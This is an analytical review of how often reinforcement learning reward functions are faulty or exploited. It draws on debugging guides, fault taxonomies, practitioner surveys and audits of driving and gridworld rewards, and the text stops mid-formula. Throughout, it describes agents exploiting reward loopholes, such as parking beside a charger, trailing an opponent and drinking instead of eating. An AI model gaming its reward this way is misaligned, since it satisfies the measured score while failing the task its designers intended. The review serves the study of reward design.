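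Schulman's suggestion to simplify the reward also changes what the agent is rewarded for. For a robot that gets +1 when it hits a target, he suggested a shaped reward based on its distance to the target, which gives the developer quicker feedback. The attendee's notes contain no warning that the agent might exploit the new reward, but PyTorch's advice includes one. In its football example, a reward for kicking the ball helps the agent discover scoring, but the agent may get more reward from kicking than from scoring.

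### Diagnosing a robot that will not dock

An invented example shows how a developer might distinguish these causes. A wheeled robot has to drive to its charger, about 20 steps away, and dock. It earns a reward of 0.1 for each step spent near the charger and 10 for docking. The attempt ends when the robot docks or after 200 steps.

Suppose the score climbs to 18 but the robot never docks. NVIDIA puts this pattern first in its list of plots to watch and says that if the reward rises while the task metrics stagnate, the agent is reward hacking and the reward function is wrong. That diagnosis is correct here. The robot parks beside the charger and earns 0.1 for each of the remaining 180 steps, a total of 18, whereas docking immediately would earn little more than 10.

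But the same plots can have another cause. Suppose docking doesn't end the attempt, and the robot earns 1 for every step it stays docked instead of a single reward of 10. Parking nearby still earns 18, but docking now earns about 180. A robot that parks is stuck in a poor local optimum, so rewriting the reward to penalize parking might be unnecessary. Knox and colleagues' comparison of returns distinguishes the two cases, and here it takes a few minutes and no training.

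The developer should also watch a video, in case the robot is docking and the evaluation code has failed to record it. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* warns that wrappers, pieces of code placed around an environment, can distort an evaluation by altering rewards or the length of attempts. Developers of language models can read samples of the output instead. walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* describes a model whose reward rises and whose answers get longer while its evaluation scores stay flat, and recommends suspecting that the reward favours length.

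If the robot's score stays near zero instead, the most likely causes are an implementation bug and a lack of exploration. The developer can start by comparing the robot's behaviour with random movement. OpenAI recommends this comparison because random behaviour can easily look like the early stages of learning. Random movement also shows whether the robot ever gets near the charger by chance. If it never does, the developer could start the robot closer to the charger, since according to Schulman, an agent will probably not learn a behaviour that a random policy never produces.

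If the robot sometimes reaches the charger by acting randomly, the next step is to run the same learning code on an easy task such as CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. If the agent fails to learn that task, the code probably has a bug or a bad setting. The code may still have a bug if the agent succeeds, since Achiam warns that broken code sometimes works in one environment and not in others. The developer can then run a trusted implementation on the docking task. If that version learns to dock, the fault is in the developer's own code or settings.

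If the trusted version fails too, the developer can try driving the robot by hand, using only the images the agent receives. Schulman recommended this kind of test, and Unity's *Environment Design Best Practices*, a guide for game developers, has similar advice. The test would have helped at OpenAI, where an agent was playing the submarine game Seaquest badly and researchers discovered that their conversion to greyscale had made the fish invisible. If a person docks the robot and the attempt scores no better than failed ones, the reward function is at fault, even though the flat score looked like a coding problem.

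In the third pattern, the score rises with some seeds and stays flat with others. Since the code and the reward are the same in every run, practitioners usually suspect chance and settings that barely work, and they check by running more seeds. Achiam recommends at least three and preferably ten, and NVIDIA recommends at least five. If the settings succeed one time in three, as Rahtz's did, the chance that every run fails is about 30 percent with three seeds, 13 percent with five and 2 percent with ten. Similarly, if the agent finds a reward bug in a third of runs, the chance that the bug appears in none of three runs is about 30 percent.

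It also helps to watch the high-scoring runs before blaming the low-scoring ones on bad luck. Under the original docking reward, a robot that exploits the loophole scores 18 and one that has learned to dock scores just over 10, so a developer who keeps only the best-scoring seed would discard the robot that works.

### Guides for people who write their own rewards

The guides' silence about reward design is weak evidence about projects in which people write their own reward functions, because the tasks the guides' authors had in mind already come with one. Achiam suggests practising on CartPole and HalfCheetah, Schulman knew the simulated hopping robot best, and OpenAI was testing its code on Atari games. *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, probably describes a typical reader's project. It covers re-implementing DQN, a well-known algorithm for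 playing Atari games, after studying Rahtz's and Achiam's essays. Like Tessler's work on the standard control tasks, this involves no reward design.

The Stable-Baselines3 guide is a useful comparison because it has separate advice for different readers. For those implementing an algorithm, it covers wrongly shaped arrays, which cause silent errors, and handling time limits, but not reward design. It advises those creating a custom environment to start with a shaped reward. In its general discussion of the limits of reinforcement learning, the guide adds that designing an adequate reward often requires expert knowledge and takes "several iterations".

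Unity, whose readers also build their own tasks, has a section on rewards right after its general advice. NVIDIA goes further and makes comparing reward with task metrics the first monitoring step. Reward design therefore gets more attention where readers have to do it themselves, as one would expect if reward bugs were a regular problem in such projects.

However, this advice is not strong evidence that reward functions are a usual cause of failed training. NVIDIA says its tips reflect its own team's setup and may not apply elsewhere. The tips accompany a toolkit for humanoid robots that *AGILE* (2026) describes, and by then reward hacking was so well known that a developer might have included a warning without having met many cases. The check also takes little effort, so it would be worth doing even if it rarely found a problem. The "several iterations" in Stable-Baselines3's advice could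 be needed because the agent learned nothing from a draft reward or because it exploited one, and the advice doesn't specify which happens more often.

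## What do developer surveys and bug databases count?

Debugging guides are based on their writers' own experience. Software engineering researchers have instead tried to count the problems that developers report in public. They collect questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help, and problem reports, called "issues", from the code-sharing site GitHub. They read each item, decide what caused the problem and sort the causes into a taxonomy, a tree of categories. They usually then survey developers to check that the categories match the developers' own experience.

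Studies report figures for reward problems ranging from 0 to 86 percent. The figures differ mostly because researchers counted different things as problems and calculated percentages of different totals.

### A count with no reward faults

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues published what they describe as the first taxonomy of such faults. They chose four software packages: OpenAI Gym, which supplies ready-made environments, and Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce, which supply learning algorithms. Their search of Stack Overflow returned 2,072 questions, and they kept the 329 with an answer the asker had accepted. They added 432 closed issues from the packages' GitHub pages, for a total of 761 items.

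Only 27 of these items, or 3.5 percent, entered the taxonomy as faults specific to deep reinforcement learning. The researchers sorted them into 11 types, none of which concerns reward design. The types include forgetting to restart the environment after an attempt, updating the wrong neural network and choosing a poor rate of exploration. In a typical case, an agent learning to balance the pole in CartPole got stuck at a low score because its developer had forgotten to make it try random actions.

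This zero follows almost directly from the definition of a fault. Nikanjam and colleagues looked for mistakes people make when implementing a learning algorithm. They dropped ordinary programming errors, errors in the packages themselves and items whose root cause they could not determine. They regarded the reward function as part of the problem the algorithm has to solve. By this definition, a program that correctly maximises a badly chosen reward has no fault. The agent in OpenAI's boat race, for example, would not count as faulty, because its learning algorithm worked very well.

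In the survey that followed, the researchers emailed 210 people and received 19 responses. They asked whether respondents had encountered each of the 11 types, how serious it was and how hard it was to fix. Seventeen of the 19 (89 percent) had encountered missing exploration, and 12 considered it both major and hard to fix. Under the definition used, the list had no type for reward problems, so the researchers did not ask about them.

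At the end, however, the survey asked what the list had missed. Three of the 19 respondents brought up how a problem is formulated, including its evaluation metrics and reward function. One mentioned "Problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning." Nikanjam and colleagues judged that these comments were not directly about faults in programs and left them out of the taxonomy. A direct question would probably have drawn many more such reports, because people answering an open question at the end of a survey rarely list every problem they have met.

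The sample is also small. If one in 20 faults of the kind they collected were a reward bug, a sample of 27 would contain none about a quarter of the time. So even with a broader definition, finding none would have been weak evidence that reward bugs are rare.

*Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a 2023 study of a later stage of development, has no reward category either. Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues examined 357 Stack Overflow questions about moving trained agents onto servers, phones, web browsers and game engines. They sorted the difficulties into 31 kinds in 11 groups, such as communication between components and saving or loading the agent. Developers at this stage have already trained and checked their agents, so they have either fixed any reward bug or missed it.

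### Reward faults in an extended taxonomy

Another team later extended the taxonomy of Nikanjam and colleagues and added a category for the reward function. They drew on GitHub, Stack Overflow and two related question sites, one for data science and one for artificial intelligence. Of the 112 instances in their taxonomy, 35 are in the reward category, which is the largest, ahead of the training process with 25.

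These 35 instances include several different things:

| Entry in the reward category | Instances | Could it be a reward bug? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suboptimal reward function | 15 | yes, though it may only slow learning |
| Reward not defined for all behaviour | 1 | yes |
| Shaping potential not zero at the end of an attempt | 2 | yes |
| Sparse reward | 1 | no, it is only hard to learn from |
| Reward scaling missing, unnecessary or applied in the wrong order | 9 | usually not |
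| Suboptimal discount factor | 7 | only under a broad definition |

"Suboptimal reward function" is the most common entry in the taxonomy. The team's example is a four-legged robot that is rewarded for speed and penalized for vibration and energy use, with weights the developer has to set by hand. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per step for walking and uses 4 units of energy. If the penalty is 0.1 points per unit, walking scores 0.6 per step. If the penalty is 0.3, walking scores -0.2 per step and standing still is better, so the reward has a bug. A less extreme mistake in the weights might produce an ugly gait, or slow learning without changing which gait is best. All of these mistakes could appear in the taxonomy as a suboptimal reward function.

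The entry on shaping potentials concerns a mistake in potential-based shaping, which Krakovna and colleagues mention as a safe way to add hints. If Φ(s) is the designer's rating of state s, called its potential, and one ignores discounting, the extra rewards add up over an attempt to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one. An agent can therefore earn extra reward by ending the attempt in a highly rated place. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. The extra reward is then the same for all attempts that begin in the same place, and it cannot change their ranking.

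As an invented example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit 5 metres to the east, and falling into a pit 8 metres to the east ends the attempt. The designer gives each position a potential equal to its distance in metres east of the start, and adds each change in potential to the reward. Leaving by the exit then earns 1 + 5 = 6, and falling into the pit earns 8. If the designer sets the potential to zero at both the exit and the pit, the exit earns 1 and the pit earns 0. Failing to do this is an implementation bug, because the designer has applied a known method incorrectly, but it also makes the unwanted behaviour score better.

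Most scaling problems are bad settings, for the same reasons that apply to the advice in debugging guides. Clipping, which the team treats as an alternative to scaling in some environments, can be an exception. If a program cuts every reward above 1 down to 1, a target worth 10 points becomes no more attractive than one worth 1.

A discount factor that is too low can make the agent prefer a small reward now to a large one later, even if the reward function is correct. Morovati and colleagues, in another study discussed below, classify the discount factor as a hyperparameter, so the same mistake would count as a reward problem in one taxonomy but not the other.

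At most 18 of the 112 instances (16 percent) fit the definition of a reward bug, or 25 (22 percent) counting the discount factors. The taxonomy doesn't record whether an agent exploited any of them.

The 16 percent is also a share of a restricted set of faults. The team excluded generic coding errors, generic neural network faults and mistakes that affect only people who re-implement a learning algorithm. This leaves out many of the errors Achiam warns about, and including them would make reward bugs a smaller share.

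The items were also difficult to sort. Two people labelled each one, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.546 before the labellers discussed their differences, below a common minimum of 0.667, and 0.926 afterwards. Two developers might similarly disagree about whether a robot needed a better reward or more exploration.

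### Eighty-six percent of practitioners

The highest figure comes from Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*. They collected 2,531 email addresses of contributors to GitHub projects on deep reinforcement learning and received 65 survey responses. More than half of the respondents were researchers, and 46 percent had over three years of experience in the field. The survey described 21 challenges and asked about each separately.

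Of the 65 respondents, 56 (86 percent) had met challenges with reward, more than with anything else. Environments followed at 83 percent, hyperparameters at 80 percent and the general design of a solution at 75 percent. Thirty-two percent rated the severity of reward challenges as minor, 37 percent as major and 31 percent as critical. Twenty-eight percent rated the effort needed to deal with them as low, 28 percent as medium and 44 percent as high.

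(The severity and effort percentages probably cover all 65 people, although Morovati and colleagues describe these as follow-up questions for those who had met the challenge. For instance, about 25 people had met difficulties with using a library's commands, and the study reports that 86 percent rated them minor. No whole number of people out of 25 gives 86 percent, but 56 out of 65 does. If so, some people rated the severity of reward challenges they had never met.)

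A challenge is much broader than a reward bug. Morovati and colleagues define it as any difficulty in completing a development task, and stress that it need not involve a fault. In one of their examples of a reward challenge, a developer building an agent for the game Flappy Bird did not know how to make the program detect from the screen whether the bird had scored or died. The developer had no working reward function yet, so no agent could have exploited it.

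Their other example is a reward with no penalty for each extra time step. If an agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal and there is no discounting, a slow route earns as much as a fast one. This is a tie like the one between cleaning the whole house and cleaning only the attic in the example from Skalse and colleagues. The reward does not reflect the designer's preference for speed, but no unwanted behaviour scores higher than the wanted one.

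A respondent could also have answered yes because a sparse reward gave the agent nothing to learn from, or because it took a week to balance the weights in a shaped reward. The survey did not separate these experiences from seeing an agent exploit a loophole. If everyone who had seen an exploit answered yes, 86 percent is an upper limit on the share of respondents who had seen one, and the survey gives no useful lower limit. The 86 percent also counts people over their whole careers, so someone who had one difficult reward in 20 projects counts the same as someone who had 20.

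The respondents also weren't a random sample. If the researchers wrote to every address they collected, fewer than 3 percent of people responded. People who had struggled with reinforcement learning may have been more willing to fill in a survey about its difficulties. That would raise the figures for all the challenges, but it doesn't explain why reward ranked first.

### Twenty-one questions about rewards

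The same study's Stack Overflow data give a very different impression. Morovati and colleagues found 3,083 questions, kept the 927 that had an accepted answer and discarded 57 as irrelevant. Some of the remaining 870 belonged in more than one category, so the final taxonomy contains 885 entries. Only 21 of them, or 2.4 percent, are in the reward category. The largest category, with 253 entries, is questions about concepts, such as what a symbol in an algorithm means.

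The reward category covers implementation, so it leaves out a separate group of 37 conceptual questions about how to formulate rewards, states and actions. Another 99 questions ask how to design a solution to a whole problem, such as an agent that plays mini-golf, and some of these presumably involve the reward too. Counting all 136 as reward questions would raise the total to 157, or 18 percent, but the true share must be lower because both groups also cover other subjects.

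Few of the questions are about rewards, though 86 percent of the practitioners surveyed have had trouble with them. The gap is just as large for environments, with 15 questions and 83 percent of respondents, and for hyperparameters, with 10 questions and 80 percent. A respondent could say yes to all 21 challenges, while most questions counted toward only one category. Of these three challenges, reward has both the most questions and the highest share of respondents.

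Experience also explains some of the difference. Morovati and colleagues suggest that beginners ask about basic concepts, whereas the people in their survey already understood these and struggled to apply them to new problems. About half the respondents said they had not found the concepts a challenge. Beginners training an agent on CartPole or an Atari game also don't have to write a reward function. The share of reward questions would probably be higher among people building their own tasks, but the study does not separate them.

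The taxonomies from Nikanjam's and Morovati's teams are not based on independent samples. The teams share several members, both worked at Polytechnique Montréal, and Morovati's dataset contains all the Stack Overflow questions from Nikanjam's earlier one. The change from no reward faults to 21 reward questions is therefore largely a result of counting difficulties instead of faults.

### Reward bugs that nobody posts

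Forum questions and closed issues probably undercount reward bugs by a wide margin, partly because a program with a reward bug runs without an error. The developer has no error message to copy into a question. If the agent is exploiting its reward, the score rises, and the developer may think training is going well.

If the developer does watch the agent, the cause is often clear. Someone who sees a boat circling the same three targets can guess that the targets are worth too many points and change the reward without asking anyone. But a score that stays flat for a week could have many causes, so the developer has more reason to ask for help. Forum posts therefore over-represent problems that developers can't explain. This fits Lehman and colleagues' observation that researchers tend to fix a misspecified objective and move on.

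All three fault and challenge taxonomies exclude questions without accepted answers, and a question about a reward may never get one. A missing line of code has a definite fix, but a reward function depends on the task, so a stranger can usually only suggest something to try. The asker then has to retrain the agent, possibly for days, to find out whether the suggestion worked.

To check what this rule removed, Nikanjam's team read a random sample of 207 of the 1,743 excluded questions and classed 27 percent as implementation questions. These included questions about applying reinforcement learning to a specific problem, such as making a vehicle seek a target. The team commented that such questions have no absolute answer. If the sample was representative, the rule removed about 470 implementation questions, more than the 329 questions of all kinds that it kept. Nobody has counted how many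 of those removed were about rewards, but the rule would probably have removed a question about a vehicle that circles its target instead of stopping there.

GitHub issues may also miss reward problems. The maintainers of a package such as Keras-rl can fix its algorithms but not a reward function in a user's own project, so users have little reason to report a bad reward to them. If a user does report one, the maintainers may close the issue because their package is working correctly. Still, eight of the 15 suboptimal reward functions in the extended taxonomy came from GitHub, and the other seven came from the question sites.

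The search rules exclude further cases. The team behind the extended taxonomy dropped questions with "how" in the title, to avoid requests for instructions. This rule would drop "How should I reward a robot for docking?" but keep "Robot refuses to dock", though both might come from the same project. On GitHub, the team kept only issues with a label such as "bug" or "error", and code changes whose descriptions included the word "fix". They would miss a code change that closed a loophole if the developer described it as "lower bonus near charger".

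Searching for "reward fault" would not help much, because some software testers use the phrase for nearly the opposite problem. For them, a reward fault occurs when an agent collects less reward than it should, as when a driverless car arrives an hour late. If the car arrives early because it ignores stop signs, they call that a functional fault, even if the reward function encouraged it.

Testers also find it easier to imitate other faults. A tool based on the extended taxonomy deliberately inserts faults into programs so that developers can check whether their tests catch them. It can alter the reward in three ways, by changing the discount factor, making the reward sparse or changing its scale. A program can make these changes to any task automatically, but to make the reward favour the wrong behaviour, someone would first have to work out the right behaviour for that task.

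Morovati and colleagues worried that Stack Overflow might mainly reflect beginners' problems, so they also looked for difficulties in the 100 most popular GitHub projects on deep reinforcement learning. They searched for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex", found 746 occurrences and read a random sample of 254. In the code changes, they found no mention of difficulties with reinforcement learning, and the issues were mostly requests for help with using the software. They concluded that experienced developers generally don't describe their difficulties on GitHub. The choice of search words may have contributed to this result, since a developer who fixes a reward function is more likely to describe the change, for example as "add lap bonus", than to write that reward design is difficult.

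## How often do reward functions prove faulty when someone checks them?

Surveys and forum posts record only the reward problems that developers noticed and chose to mention. In an audit, someone inspects the reward functions directly, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. One research group audited published reward functions for driving, and a second, with some of the same members, audited functions that volunteers wrote for a small test task. Both groups found faults in most of the functions they tested, but neither counted how often agents exploited those faults.

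### Nineteen papers about driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. These included every such paper they found in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 to study closely and asked the authors for missing details. Only one of the 10 had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt.

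Thirteen of the 19 papers used a shaped reward, and another two arguably did. Designers rewarded overtaking, for example, and penalized changing lanes, straying from the middle of the lane or having the turn signal on. These hints about how to drive often match good driving but sometimes work against it. An agent that loses points for changing lanes is less likely to learn to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers were studied closely, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

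Shaping alone doesn't make a reward function faulty, so Knox and colleagues also compared the returns of two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should get the higher return. They could estimate both returns for nine of the 10 functions, and in seven of those the car that crashed got the higher return.

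One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the papers used. The reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for moving into the other lane and, according to Knox and colleagues, at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. A parked car earns 0, and a car that arrives safely earns 1,003.

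The safe drive still scores highest, so an agent that could drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing. The fault matters for agents that can't drive perfectly, because one that can only stay parked or crash on every trip scores higher by crashing. The reward function also does little to discourage risky driving in general, since an agent that crashes loses little more than the points for the rest of the trip.

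### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

Two of the nine functions did rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

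which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

One of the two functions was for crossing an intersection. The agent loses 0.01 points per time step of a fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and earns −1. The break-even point is therefore

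p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835

An agent that gets across more than 83.5 percent of the time scores higher by driving than by waiting, even if it crashes on about one trip in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it to a distance per collision:

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, here about 5.1, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. With a route of about 20 metres, this reward function allows a crash every 0.11 kilometres, and the other, for driving through a crowd, allows one every 1.02 kilometres. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, who by a rough estimate crash about 2,000 times less often than the crowd-driving function allows.

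Some of these comparisons are a little unfair. One of the seven functions that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight functions favoured the crash. The intersection figure is low partly because the route consists entirely of a dangerous manoeuvre, while the figures for human drivers cover all kinds of road.

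Designers may also have had a reason to keep crash penalties low. An agent drives badly at the start of training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty as the agent improves. Their answer is sound, but some designers may still have set low penalties deliberately to help the agent learn. Such a reward function is a poor description of the designer's aim, even if it was a sensible choice for training.

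Knox and colleagues also judged that all 10 functions left out at least one thing that matters in driving, such as passenger comfort or fuel use. This result depends on their own list of what matters. Like the formal definition of hackability, this standard is so strict that nearly any practical reward function would fail it.

### Faults that trial and error removes

Despite these results, Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the driving research. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them, since anyone who saw a car driving in circles for points would change the reward before publishing. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted the terms or their weights by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily.

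*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) retells a case in which the designers documented such a change. Sony AI trained an agent to play the racing game Gran Turismo by rewarding it for progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for passing other cars. An auditor who saw only the final function might class the passing reward as another shaping term and not learn that it had fixed an earlier fault.

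Some projects need few repairs. Mathewson also quotes the OpenAI team that trained an agent to play the video game Dota. Dota experts wrote the reward at the start of the project, and the team had tweaked it only "a handful of times since".

Trial and error removes a fault only if the agent finds it during testing and the designer notices it and cares. Milder faults can remain. In the racing game paper that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, which kept it from taking the best line. Knox and colleagues count this as a loophole that the agent had learned. The reward's designers knew about it and published the function anyway.

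Designers can also miss faults that an agent takes a long time to find. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to test drafts of the reward function, which would give it time to find loopholes that the earlier agents missed.

Because of this filter, an audit of published functions will undercount the projects that had an exploited reward bug at some stage. Most of the faults it does find are ones that agents did not conspicuously exploit in the designers' tests. A high fault rate among published functions is therefore weak evidence of how the published agents behaved.

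The driving papers don't answer the question either. Many of the agents crashed often, but most of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards compared agents by measures other than return. Without the returns, a reader can't tell whether an agent crashed because its reward function penalized crashes only lightly or because the agent had not finished learning to drive.

### Twenty-four designers and their latest reward function

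Learning what happens before publication requires asking the designers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two American research universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and they were asked about the most recent one. The survey therefore gives a rate per project, unlike the questionnaires that ask developers about difficulties over their whole careers.

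Half of the 24 respondents had most recently worked on a robotics task, and a third on a gridworld, a simple task in which an agent moves between squares. Fifteen had started at least partly from a reward function that someone else had written, 15 said they had shaped theirs, and 22 had refined theirs by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether the respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

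| Answer | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exploited a loophole, and the designer changed the reward to remove it | 7 | 29% |
| The agent stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and the designer changed the reward | 13 | 54% |
| The agent stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and the designer changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 | 46% |
| No suboptimal behaviour | 4 | 17% |

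Seven projects in 24 is probably the closest any survey of practitioners has come to a base rate for exploited reward bugs, but the figure is rough. If the 24 people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent, but they were volunteers from four institutions.

The figure leaves out loopholes that nobody noticed, although most respondents had a reasonable chance of spotting odd behaviour, since 18 had watched the trained agent and 15 had plotted some measure of performance. It may also leave out loopholes that a designer saw but tolerated, because the answer combined seeing a loophole with removing it. On the other hand, the figure may include behaviour that wasn't a loophole, because respondents judged for themselves what counted as one. Some may have counted halfway behaviour, as when Popov and colleagues' robot held on to its brick, which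 could equally be a poor local optimum.

Stalled training was more common than loopholes, as Irpan's essay would suggest. Depending on how many respondents gave both answers about stalling, between 13 and 20 had seen it, two to three times as many as had seen a loophole. The ratio among runs could be much higher, since a project with one exploited run and 50 stalled ones counts once in each category. But if nearly three in ten projects include a loophole, a designer who works on several should expect to encounter one.

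### Writing a reward for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, which has a 10 percent chance of returning on each later step. The true task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent goes back and forth between the two corners.

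The participants had about an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise would have matched the true task metric, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of the participants shaped their rewards.

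One participant chose these values:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, with the highest reward for being fed and not thirsty. The ranking looks sensible, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and under this function the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

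Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. An agent that walks there without becoming thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. If it then eats for 10 steps, which is about the average time before thirst returns, it earns another 10. It can no longer eat, so it walks back hungry and thirsty and loses 9. The trip takes 28 steps and earns 3.7, while drinking for 28 steps would earn up to 8.4. The agent also has only a 39 percent chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. The policy that earns the most reward therefore never eats, and it scores zero on the true task metric.

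Most participants (83 percent) mentioned ranking states this way. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits each state.

### Sixteen faulty functions out of thirty

Booth and colleagues tested the submitted functions with value iteration, a planning method that calculates a nearly optimal policy from full knowledge of the task's rules, so the test did not rely on a learning agent. They ran it once with the participant's reward function and discount factor and once with the exact reward of 1 for being fed. If the two policies scored the same on the true task metric, they counted the participant's function as valid for that layout of food and water.

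With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the functions were valid. With them in opposite corners, only 14 of the 30 were valid, so 16 participants (53 percent) had written a function that failed to encode the task in some layouts. Another participant's function, for example, gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It worked when the food was close, but when it was far away the best policy was to remain hungry.

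The failure rate was higher on the larger grid. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, and eight of them (67 percent) submitted functions that failed. Booth and colleagues saw these participants struggling and switched to a 4 × 4 grid, on which eight of the other 18 participants (44 percent) submitted functions that failed. The difference could be chance with so few people, but one would expect it because a longer walk makes staying at the water more attractive.

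Participants also had little opportunity to notice that their functions failed in some layouts. The program drew a new layout each time they trained an agent, and they tried about four reward functions each. Food and water are in opposite corners in four of the 12 possible layouts. If all layouts are equally likely, someone who trains four agents has about a 20 percent chance of seeing none of those four. A participant who did see one was probably testing an earlier draft at the time.

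All but one of the 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. More experienced designers might do better, and so might these participants with a week instead of an hour. The test was also strict, because a function failed if its best policy fell short in any layout, and a badly chosen discount factor could make it fail too. But the task was much simpler than driving. It needed only four numbers, and the instructions included the true task metric, which designers of real tasks often have to work out for themselves.

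### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

The study also looked for overfitting, where a designer tunes a reward function to one learning algorithm or its settings and it works less well with others. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every function each participant had tried. They called a participant's final choice overfitted if a rejected function did clearly better with at least one algorithm. The threshold was 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 attempts, or four per attempt. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted.

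This measure counts a final choice as losing if it loses any one of several comparisons. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues instead compare average performance across the three algorithms, and the count falls to 11 of 24, or 46 percent.

A function can be overfitted without containing a reward bug. One participant rejected a function that led to about 28 fed steps per attempt with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that led to 0.2. The rewards in the two functions have roughly similar proportions, but those in the second are 50 to 150 times larger in magnitude. The difference in results may therefore come more from the scale of the reward than from what it encourages.

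An algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions using different discount factors and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost nothing in common. Agents trained on one function averaged about 6 fed steps per attempt at 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. A designer who had tried only 0.99 might well have blamed the reward function and rewritten it.

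### From faulty to exploited

The share of agents that misbehaved may differ from 53 percent, because a learning agent may never find the policy that value iteration calculates. An agent can easily discover the fault in the drinking example, because it only has to reach the water and stay there. Other faults may require a long and unlikely sequence of actions. An agent can also do badly with a valid reward function, for instance if it never learns to fetch water before it eats.

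The same is true of the driving audit. A function that ranks a crash above a parked car has a fault even if every agent trained on it drives safely. The two quantities are related by

share of functions exploited = share faulty × share of faulty functions that agents exploit

If 53 percent of functions are faulty, the share exploited is about 13 percent if agents exploit a quarter of the faulty ones and 48 percent if they exploit nine in ten. Neither audit measured how often agents exploit faulty functions, though experiments that train agents on known faults can estimate it. The 24 designers surveyed reported exploitation directly, but they could report only what they noticed.

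The second factor also depends on where people use the agent. Someone who trained an agent with food and water always close together would find far fewer exploits in the same hungry-agent functions than someone who also tried putting them in opposite corners.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Designers could fix many faults before training if they could recognise a faulty reward function by reading it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested this ability in 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert on the task, along with video clips. They then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the true task metric.

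Participants chose the better reward function in a pair 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, while three were right every time. The pairs were probably harder than usual, because Muslimani and colleagues picked many of the functions for features that might mislead people, such as rewards that rank states by their immediate appeal.

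Participants did much better when they also saw an alignment score for each function. The score compares the expert's ranking with the ranking by return, one pair of trajectories at a time. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

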